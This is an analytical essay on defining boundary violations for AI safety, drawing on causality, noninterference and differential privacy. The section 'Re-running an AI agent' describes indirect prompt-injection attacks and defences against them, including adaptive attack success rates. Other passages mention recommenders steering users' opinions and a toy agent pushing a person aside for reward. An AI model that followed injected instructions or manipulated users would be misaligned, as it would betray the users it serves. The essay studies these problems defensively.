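The algorithm also takes the list of variables as given. The mouse's position would appear to be its goal if nobody had recorded the cheese, and its decision if nobody had recorded its choice. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables are listed. They advise researchers to use only variables that they know how to measure and set, which would exclude the grasshopper's skin temperature.

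Even with good variables, the extent of an agent depends on how much time is allowed for adaptation. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a trained AI policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent on this definition, but the training process that produced it is.

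The method also exposed a gap in an earlier safety analysis. *Agent Incentives* had proposed that a content recommendation system should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such models are usually built from past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the system's policy. By their test, the system may therefore still be steering opinions, which the original diagram did not show.

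### Noninterference

Someone who tests a deployed system usually cannot change its rules, and may control only a few of its inputs. Computer security has a definition that fits this situation. Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference to describe a system that keeps secrets from some of its users. Suppose that a computer receives secret and public inputs and produces outputs that the public can see. It has noninterference if, for any two sequences of inputs i₁ and i₂,

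public part of i₁ = public part of i₂ implies public part of q(i₁) = public part of q(i₂),

where q(i) is the sequence of outputs that the system produces from i. If the system behaves randomly, the probabilities of the public outputs must be the same.

In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved that noninterference is a causal property. They translate the system into a Pearl-style causal model, with a variable for each input and each public output at every time step. The system's rules become the equations for the outputs. Feeding the system a sequence of inputs is then an intervention on the input variables. The system therefore violates noninterference exactly when, for some fixed sequence of public inputs, changing the secret inputs changes the probabilities of the public outputs. If we treat the public inputs as the boundary, the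 secret inputs as the outside and the public outputs as the inside, noninterference is inward insulation.

They also proved that no test from the outside can establish either answer with certainty. Any outputs seen during a test could also have come from a system that ignores its inputs, so an apparent influence might be a coincidence. A system that showed no influence might have responded to inputs the tester did not try. She cannot rule these cases out by resetting the system and trying again, because a service such as Google's keeps changing while she tests it. Her remaining option is a randomised experiment, which can make coincidence very unlikely.

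Tschantz and colleagues studied how Google uses information about people to choose advertisements. They used browser sessions with separate cookies in place of people and gave the sessions different browsing histories. The sessions influenced one another. In four experiments, sessions that ran alone received 37, 46, 58 and 57 different advertisements, while sessions that ran alongside seven others received 25, 33, 47 and 52. Many statistical tests assume there is no such influence, but the permutation test requires only that the groups be interchangeable if the treatment has no effect.

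Datta, Tschantz and Datta built AdFisher, a tool that runs these experiments automatically (*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, 2014). According to *Data Justice Stories* (2022), AdFisher created hundreds of simulated users, and one test involved 100 employment sites. Users whose gender was set to male saw ads for higher-paying jobs many times more often than those set to female.

Another result resembles a bypass. Google's Ad Settings page was meant to show users what Google had inferred about them and give them some control over it. When simulated users visited websites about substance abuse, the advertisements they saw changed, but the settings page did not. The page was therefore not the complete channel between browsing and advertising.

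Datta and colleagues could not tell who was responsible for these effects because they could not see inside Google or its advertisers. Tschantz and colleagues had explained why this matters. Google might pass information about a user to an advertiser, which then changes its instructions to Google. An experimenter who treats Google and its advertisers as one system finds interference, but Google alone might satisfy noninterference because the user's information affects the ads only through an input from the advertiser.

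### Re-running an AI agent

AI agents that read web pages and emails face a similar problem. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a page or email, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Several recent defences run the agent again with part of its input changed, to find out what caused the action it is about to take.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time, keeping everything it has read from outside but replacing the user's request with a neutral task that should require no tools. If the agent still tries to make the same payment or send the same email, the outside text must have caused the action. The method compares only tool calls, not the agent's text, because the wording can differ even when the action is the same. It also stores tool calls from earlier steps, because the second run has no user task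 to work on and may reach the attacker's task sooner. Combined with another defence that adds to the prompt, MELON reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 0.32% on the AgentDojo benchmark, with 68.72% utility.

Zhu and colleagues describe a successful attack as one in which the agent's next action is nearly independent of the user's request, conditional on the outside text. In most systems, this would describe only screening off. Here the tester sets the model's entire input, so no hidden common cause can link the request to the action, and conditioning on an input gives the same probabilities as imposing it.

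He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, do the reverse. They keep the user's request and weaken the outside text. Another language model rewrites code-like structures as ordinary sentences, turns commands into reports ("the text states that the report should be sent") and tones down claims that some action is necessary. The ideal measure of how much the outside text drives a tool call c would be

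log p(c) − log p₀(c),

where p(c) is the probability of the call with the original text and p₀(c) its probability once the text can inform the agent but not steer it. Commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call appears again in the second run. If the tool is the same but the details differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. The agent's earlier actions stay as they were, so that the two runs do not drift apart for unrelated reasons.

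AttriGuard stopped every attack of the four standard types, but it reduced utility by about 3% and used about twice the usual number of tokens. In a further test by He and colleagues, an automated attacker with full knowledge of the defence searched for an attack that would succeed. It succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other leading defences.

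MELON in effect tests whether the outside text is enough to produce the action, while AttriGuard tests whether the action depends on the text's steering. *CausalArmor* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the influence of the user's request with that of the outside text. It removes the request and each piece of outside text in turn, and cleans up a piece only if it supports the action more than the request does.

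An action can depend heavily on outside text without anything being wrong. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but does not give her account number. The agent has to look it up, so the transfer depends on what a tool returns, even though the user chose the recipient. They constructed 24 cases in which the same authorised action used a value either from the user or from a legitimate tool. In all 24, the action scored as more like an attack when the value came from the tool, on a measure modelled on CausalArmor's. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice.

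AttriGuard also performed poorly on these cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason is that 57.5% of the unauthorised actions passed automatically without reaching the stricter check, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones. It did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents carry out 14 tasks to the end. When outside text conflicted with the user's instructions, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and in 2.9% with it. The re-runs can therefore be useful evidence of an attack, but they detect influence, which can also come from a legitimate lookup.

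### Objections to testing by intervention

Some interventions are impossible or harmful. Holding every part of a cell's membrane in one state for an hour would probably kill the cell, and researchers should not break into homes at random as an experiment. Even a harmless intervention can change a system so much that we learn little about its normal behaviour. In *When Two Become One*, Chicharro and Ledberg (2012) show that the effect of one brain region on another often cannot be used to determine how the connections between them contribute to natural activity, which is often what scientists want to know. With the thermostat, for example, fixing the heater's output makes the room's temperature follow the weather, which it normally does not. This problem matters less for insulation, which is defined by what happens when the boundary is fixed.

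Interventions can also be imprecise. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of a camera image a robot's actions depend on. It repeatedly hides random parts of the image and scores each region by how much the action changes when that region is hidden. It blurs the regions instead of blanking them out, because the robot might react to the strangeness of a blanked image rather than to the missing information. A different replacement could still give different scores. AttriGuard has the same difficulty, because rewriting a text to remove its commands may also remove facts that the agent needs.

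A third difficulty is the number of possible settings. To apply the first step of *Discovering Agents* to n two-valued variables, an experimenter observes each variable while setting the other n − 1 in every combination, which takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ experiments. That is 5,120 for ten variables and more than ten million for twenty. Random sampling reduces the work but can miss rare combinations. AttriGuard's main benchmark had 882 attack cases. If 882 independent attempts all fail, the success rate of similar attempts is probably below about 0.3%. This estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for the exceptions, which is why the success rate could rise from 0% to 6.6%.

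The most basic objection is that an intervention presupposes a boundary. A commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues points out that one agent's intervention is just another event in the world to a second agent. An experimenter who sends a visitor to the step is intervening on the street, but the dog just encounters a visitor. The commentary mentions experiments in which rats distinguished between a light or noise that signals food and the same light or noise when they caused it by pressing a lever. To do this, a rat has to treat itself as separate from the system that links the signal to the food. The commentary concludes that the modeller chooses what to count as inside or outside a system to suit a purpose, so this choice cannot settle where the physical boundary is.

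This is right about the experimenter, who has to stand outside the system she tests. If her choice of evenings depended on the dog's mood, the comparison would be worthless. But the boundary she presupposes separates her from the whole arrangement of house, bell and street. She is testing a different boundary, and the result can go against her. If the dog barks at visitors while the bell is disconnected, the bell does not insulate the house. The result does depend on the choice of variables, as it did for Google and its advertisers, and on the scale of description. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* analyses one artificial network at several scales and finds peaks of Φ at three of them: 0.453 for the smallest elements, 0.080 for groups of a few elements and 2.333 for groups of about eleven. An experiment can show whether a proposed boundary insulates what it encloses without showing that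 it was the right boundary to propose.

Several of these difficulties are smaller for digital systems. The owner of a program can copy it, restart it from a saved state and change one input at a time without harming the original. This removes the obstacle Tschantz and colleagues faced with Google, whose state they could not reset. If the copies also use the same random numbers, the owner can detect an input's influence in individual cases, which a hidden random switch would mask in an ordinary experiment. The overhead can be modest, as it is for AttriGuard.

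These advantages belong mainly to whoever runs the system. An outside auditor still has to use simulated users, and Tschantz and colleagues warn that a company might treat accounts differently if it suspects they are automated. Copying an agent also doesn't copy the people, companies and websites it deals with. If an influence leaves the agent and returns through another person, a test that re-runs only the agent will miss the part of the route outside it.

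## Which definition a boundary violation should follow

A burglar, a surgeon and a draught under the door can all affect what is behind a boundary, in ways an experiment can confirm, but only the burglar violates it. A definition for AI systems to follow should agree reasonably well with what people would call a violation. The six cases below test how closely screening off and insulation match that usage. In the table, "holds" means that the boundary passes the test.

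| Case | Screening off | Causal insulation | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected computers run copies of one program | fails | holds | no |
| A back door is unlocked, but nobody has ever used it | holds | fails | not yet |
| A swindler talks a woman into handing over her savings | holds | holds | yes |
| An insurer infers a person's health risks from public facts | fails | holds | disputed |
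| An intruder switches votes in both directions, so the totals stay the same | holds | holds for probabilities, fails case by case | yes |
| Two single-celled organisms open their membranes and exchange DNA | fails | fails | no |

Defining a violation as a failure of screening off gives the right verdict in only one undisputed case, the back door, and only because no burglar has found it. Defining it as a failure of causal insulation gives the right verdict on the two computers, and on the insurer if he does nothing wrong. Under both definitions, the swindler commits no violation, but the two organisms do.

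### What people want from the definition

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, and treats exfiltration as a loss of privacy. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, compares a person to a bacterium, which survives by controlling what passes through its membrane. He argues that boundaries are not just preferences, since an AI system would then have to settle whose preferences count before it could respect anyone's boundary.

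Critch hopes that people with different values could agree on such a test, partly because he suspects that colonies of living things tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he labels this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to find. He also cites the Belmont Report, an American code for research on human subjects, as a case where a powerful institution has already committed itself to respecting people's autonomy.

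Mutual information and causation can give opposite results, so parties who agree to use both have not yet agreed on a test. Mutual information also depends on which histories one considers likely, as the objection about Lenia showed. Two parties who distrust each other could more easily agree to run an experiment and accept its result, if they first agree on what to hold fixed.

Garrabrant's remark that it was a mistake to think of screening off as symmetric also applies to boundary violations. A spy who learns what is in a safe and a burglar who changes what is in it commit different wrongs, but a symmetric measure could assign both the same number of bits. The reader who raised the Lenia objection looked briefly for a theory that unifies informational and causal quantities, found none, and guessed that we would want a separate measure for each kind of separation.

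David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, has a more practical aim. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says he wants to formalise rules against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He takes these three from the philosopher Garrett Cullity and keeps them separate. He also agrees that protecting boundaries would cover much but not all of AI safety, and that things like clean air and water would probably need their own rules.

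*boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality* quotes his idea of a "night watchman", an AI that guarantees its citizens a basic level of security and does nothing else. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes him as saying that such protection could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the blanket. This distinction depends on where a cause comes from, so it fits insulation better than screening off. It is not completely sharp, since polluted air can cause cancer from outside.

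### Secrets that nobody took

Suppose a factory mistakenly gives two laptops the same random 128-bit key, and neither laptop ever connects to anything. Nothing at the ports of either laptop explains the match, so their insides share 128 bits of information even when the state of the ports is known. Changing the key on one laptop has no effect on the other, so neither has intruded on the other.

The owner still has reason to worry, because whoever has the other laptop can read her encrypted files if he gets hold of them. If a thief had copied her key last year, the match would be a result of that theft. In both cases the dependence is useful evidence, but the violation, if there was one, happened when somebody copied the key.

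Under functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs. Critch observes that such an agent draws its boundary around all the copies, so the two copies are not separate. But he argues that somebody must still define an algorithm's inputs, outputs and internals, so the theory moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space to the space of algorithms.

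The insurer is a harder case, and privacy researchers have argued about cases like it for years. Their main tool is differential privacy, a condition on a randomised algorithm A that turns a database into a published result. The algorithm satisfies it if

P(A(d) = o) ≤ e^ε P(A(d′) = o)

for every result o and any two databases d and d′ that differ in one person's data. With ε = 0.1, changing one person's entry can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

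Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, prove that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on causal effects. Intervening on one person's entry changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever the population is like. With ε = 0 the entry has no effect, which is noninterference. If we treat a person's entry as the inside and the published result as the outside, differential privacy is outward insulation with a tolerance set by ε.

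Differential privacy does not limit association as tightly as it limits the effect of one person's entry. In one example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's genes depend on Ada's, so the result can reflect her condition through both their entries. The probability of a result can therefore differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε) depending on her condition, instead of e^ε. If 100 participants' answers all followed from one shared cause, the factor could reach e^10, or about 22,000, at ε = 0.1, although no participant's own entry could change the probability of a result by more than 10.5%.

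This explains a long dispute over whether differential privacy assumes that people's data are independent. The causal guarantee doesn't need that assumption, but a guarantee about what observers can infer does. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes two of the usual assumptions: that the attacker already knows everyone's data except the target's, or that people's records are independent. Neither is true of Ada and Byron if the attacker is an ordinary stranger.

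The best-known example is smoking. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and established that smoking causes cancer. An insurer can use that finding to infer that a chain smoker born in the 1980s has a high risk of cancer, and charge her more. The study cannot have breached her privacy, because it never had her data. A smoker who took part is in nearly the same position. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) argues that the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so his premium would have risen anyway.

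Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, express the guarantee in terms of beliefs. They prove that, under differential privacy, an observer who sees the result draws nearly the same conclusions whether or not a particular person's data are in the database. The observer may still learn a great deal about her from the study, but he would have learned almost all of it without her data.

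Some people will find this too narrow. A later version of the causal paper, *SoK*, uses a distinction between secrets from you, which you hand over, and secrets about you, which others may work out without your help. Its example is a neural network that researchers trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. With differential privacy, each volunteer would know that her photograph made little difference to the network. But anyone could still use the network on her, or on people who had refused to take part. Her own refusal would achieve almost nothing, so a person who objected would have to persuade the other volunteers to refuse.

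Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the causal view suits an individual deciding whether to take part, and the associative view suits the participants as a group. *Optimal Local Bayesian Differential Privacy over Markov Chains* (2022) makes a similar distinction. Ordinary differential privacy helps to answer whether one person should join a study, while a Bayesian version that accounts for correlations helps to answer whether the study should happen. The paper adds that the ordinary version protects too little when all the data come from one person, as with a heart monitor, because the readings just before and after a hidden reading can reveal it.

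Nondiscrimination in law and ethics also has a causal and an associative version, as Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018) show in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*. A lender who never looks at applicants' ethnicity but uses their postcodes may satisfy the causal version and fail the associative one.

I(V;E | B) is therefore a reasonable guide to what people should publish or build, even though the insurer has not crossed anyone's boundary by drawing an inference. A spy who points a thermal camera at a house also touches nothing, but his case is different because heat travels from the house to his camera. If the people inside move, his picture changes, so the house fails the test of outward insulation.

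### Openings and events

Causal insulation covers everything that could happen outside the boundary, so it is suited to judging whether a house with an unlocked back door is secure. It can't settle whether somebody came in last Tuesday, because it isn't about a single occasion, and neither is conditional independence or Critch's infiltration.

Philosophers in the republican tradition would not call the unlocked door harmless, because they hold that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if he never does. On their view, a government that could read every citizen's letters wrongs its citizens before it opens any. But they can still distinguish the power to open a letter from opening it, and a definition of violation needs that distinction.

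Definitions of actual causation deal with particular events. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses one in which, roughly, an event caused an outcome if both happened, and if the outcome would have been different had the event been different while certain other facts stayed as they actually were. Holding those facts fixed matters when something else would have caused the outcome if the event had not. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp, mistaking it for a rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees, so without the bomb they would have died anyway. But the rebels never actually attacked. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

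An event can cause a person's injury without harming that person. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries. The car caused Bob's injuries, but whether it harmed him depends on what we compare them with. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a default level of well-being, and count an event as harmful if it causes a person to end up below that level. People can disagree about the default, as they do in some disputes over euthanasia. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition identifies the source of such disagreements.

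### An intruder who leaves the averages alone

Suppose that 60 of 100 voters choose Adams and 40 choose Baker. An intruder gets into the voting machine and switches ten votes each way. The count is still 60 to 40, and a vote picked at random still has a 60% probability of being for Adams. Without a record of who chose whom, an observer finds no dependence, and an experimenter who lets the intruder in on only some days finds no effect. Yet the intruder has changed 20 people's votes. Any test that compares only probabilities misses the intruder, as it misses the hidden mask, but this example doesn't require a fair coin.

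Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a medical example. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80 out of 100 patients survive:

| Out of 100 patients | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
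|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | – | – |
| First treatment | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Second treatment | 80 | 40 | 10 |

The ten in the last cell would have recovered without treatment. To count them, Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action a, after an outcome y in circumstances x, as

h(a,x,y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a,x,y) max{0, U(ā,x,y*) − U(a,x,y)}.

Here ā is a default action, such as giving no treatment, y* is an outcome that might have followed from it, and U measures how well off the person is. The maximum keeps the losses and discards the gains, so saving some people cannot offset killing others. The expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. An agent that wants to avoid harm can then maximise U − λh, where a larger λ makes it more reluctant to cause losses.

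This differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another example, an assistant manages Alice's 80-dollar investment. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds ten dollars for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of 100 dollars becomes a loss of 2,000. One that penalises variance shrinks or cancels the investment and never makes the trade, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. One that penalises causing harm never reduces her expected return. The choice can also matter in practice. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

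The main objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. A perfect trial of the two treatments gives the same figures for both, and shows only that each kills between 0 and 20% of patients. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) set out an "interventionist" definition of harm, which experiments can measure. Under this definition, a doctor harms a patient by choosing a treatment with a worse expected result than the alternative, given what is known about patients like her. Neither of the two treatments is then harmful compared with no treatment. They argue that this is closer to how medical ethics works, since a doctor who gives an accepted treatment has taken due care even if some patients would have done better without it.

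Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) go further in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, a reply to Scott Mueller and Pearl. They argue that the two analyses always lead to the same determinations of harm. People who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them would then make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

Whether the treatments are a counterexample depends largely on how doctors know that the second one kills. If a post-mortem can distinguish poisoning from the disease, then death by poisoning is a recorded outcome, and a definition based on experiments can give it extra weight. Similarly, paper ballots would show that the voting machine recorded Baker for one in six of Adams's voters and Adams for one in four of Baker's. If no such record exists, the voters have still suffered a violation, but nobody can enforce a rule against it. A safety rule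 that relies on counterfactual harm therefore needs either good records of individual cases or a causal model that people have reason to trust.

### Influence through the proper channel

A swindler leaves his victim's boundary intact. He affects her only through her eyes and ears, so he has no effect on her when what she sees and hears is held fixed. According to a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, it is little comfort to know that an attacker can only hijack you through the recognised channel. Leaving speech out of the boundary would not help, because every conversation would then be a bypass, and a shouted warning of fire would count the same as fraud.

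Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a way to single out one kind of influence. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do damage by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Instead of asking the agent to leave the delicate part alone, they remove its reason to interfere. The agent scores each action a by

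U(a, Z_ā),

which is the reward the action would bring if the delicate part, Z, developed as it would have under a default action ā. Where an insulation test holds the boundary fixed, the designer here holds Z at its default course in the agent's calculations, so that the agent gains nothing by changing it.

In their simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path a reward of 10, but a man is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its rewards as if the man would stay where he is whatever the agent does, so pushing him has no value and the agent takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

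Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommendation systems that choose among ten types of article for ten types of user. In the simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so a system can make its users more predictable. The method slowed this drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An agent with no incentive to change people can still change them, so the method is safe only if accidental influence does little damage. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone also cannot identify the effects that the method requires, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

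The idea suggests testing whether the swindler's advice changes with his commission. An honest financial adviser would recommend the same fund whether or not he earned a commission on it. If the swindler's advice does change, he is choosing his words to profit from her mistaken belief. Kenton and colleagues look for an agent's goals in the same way.

But teachers and doctors also choose their words for their effect on what people believe, and a good teacher would change her explanation if it stopped working. So the test can show that somebody aims to change a belief, but we must judge separately whether it was legitimate to target that belief and to use that method. Farquhar and colleagues leave that judgement to whoever decides which parts of the world are delicate. Ahad and colleagues found the same limit with AI agents, where a payment that the user had authorised could depend heavily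 on outside text.

### Consent

When two paramecia exchange DNA, each ends up with genes that depend on the other's. Screening off and insulation both fail, just as they would if a virus had injected its genes. Critch distinguishes the exchange from an infection because one paramecium opens its membrane in a way that lets the other's decision rule keep operating and determine whether it opens too.

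This difference is causal. If the paramecium's own rule had led to a decision not to open the membrane, the membrane would have stayed closed, whereas the virus would have got in regardless. Records of decisions and openings might not show this difference, because a chemical in the water could both dissolve membranes and trigger the decision to open them. The decision and the opening would then always occur together, even though the decision had no effect on the opening.

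Davidad's example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* is a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. A guardian that prevented every breach of the skin would stop the operation. To allow for such agreements, davidad would prefer Critch's fuller idea of "boundary protocols", rules by which living systems open their boundaries to each other. In 2024 he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

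Even the right causal dependence does not guarantee consent. A woman who opens her door to a thief dressed as a police officer makes the decision herself, and he would have stayed outside if she had refused. But he deceived her into it, so her decision does not count as consent, and a definition of consent has to include some account of manipulation. A patient under anaesthetic cannot refuse at the time, so her consent depends on what she decided beforehand.

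A reader's comment on the same dialogue lists boundaries that people have to choose, such as property and town boundaries, which vary with law and custom. The reader also asks how much of a toxin one person may give another before it becomes a violation. Everyone breathes out carbon dioxide, and a little alcohol in someone's food is different from a lot. Even with a causal measure of an effect's size, people have to decide how large an effect they will accept.

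### Where each kind of measure is strongest

Measuring boundary violations causally lets us assign responsibility for them. If two neighbours both open their curtains at sunrise, their actions are statistically dependent, even though neither has done anything to the other. An AI system penalised for every such dependence would be penalised for things it did not do, and could reduce the penalty by behaving at random. If it were penalised only for its effects on people, it would have to change those effects to reduce the penalty.

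Causal measures are also more stable when circumstances change. If a burglar found the unused switch in the garden shed and began flipping it half the time, I(V;E | B) would rise from 0 to 1 bit, although nobody had touched the wiring. An experimenter would measure the same effect before and after. Richens and colleagues prove a related result about harm for any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes. Under mild conditions, some change in how outcomes follow from actions will make the objective favour needlessly harmful actions, even if the system retrains afterwards. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely, but a designer cannot exclude it by choosing a better objective of the same kind.

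One argument for observational measures is that nobody may experiment on most of the boundaries that matter. Detectives and auditors also arrive after the event and have only a record to work from. Suppose a company notices that a rival's secret bids always follow its own by a few dollars. It can tighten its security before finding out how its bids might be leaking. The pattern might have an innocent explanation, such as a market report that both companies read, but it is a good reason to investigate.

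An experimenter can test only the routes she thinks of, but unexplained dependence can appear through any route, including a leak that nobody intended or listed as an input, such as the sound of a keyboard. Observation also reveals the combined effect of many small contributions. In the survey, each of the 100 people's entries hardly mattered on its own, but together they may have given away a secret about all of them.

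Insulation is the right standard for judging a lock, a membrane or a computer's defences in advance, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried. Dependence given the boundary is the better warning sign in records, and the better guide to what a group should publish. Saying that a violation has taken place requires a causal claim about a particular event, namely that someone's action changed the inside or carried something out of it, and that the inside had not freely allowed this. By that definition, the vote-switcher and the swindler committed violations, but the surgeon, the paramecia and the owner of the second laptop did not.

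Critch hopes for a test that people with different values could share. This is realistic for the first half of that claim, because who affected whom is a question of fact, even when it is hard to answer. It is more difficult for "freely", which depends on which kinds of influence people consider legitimate. People can't settle this question by measuring mutual information or with an intervention.
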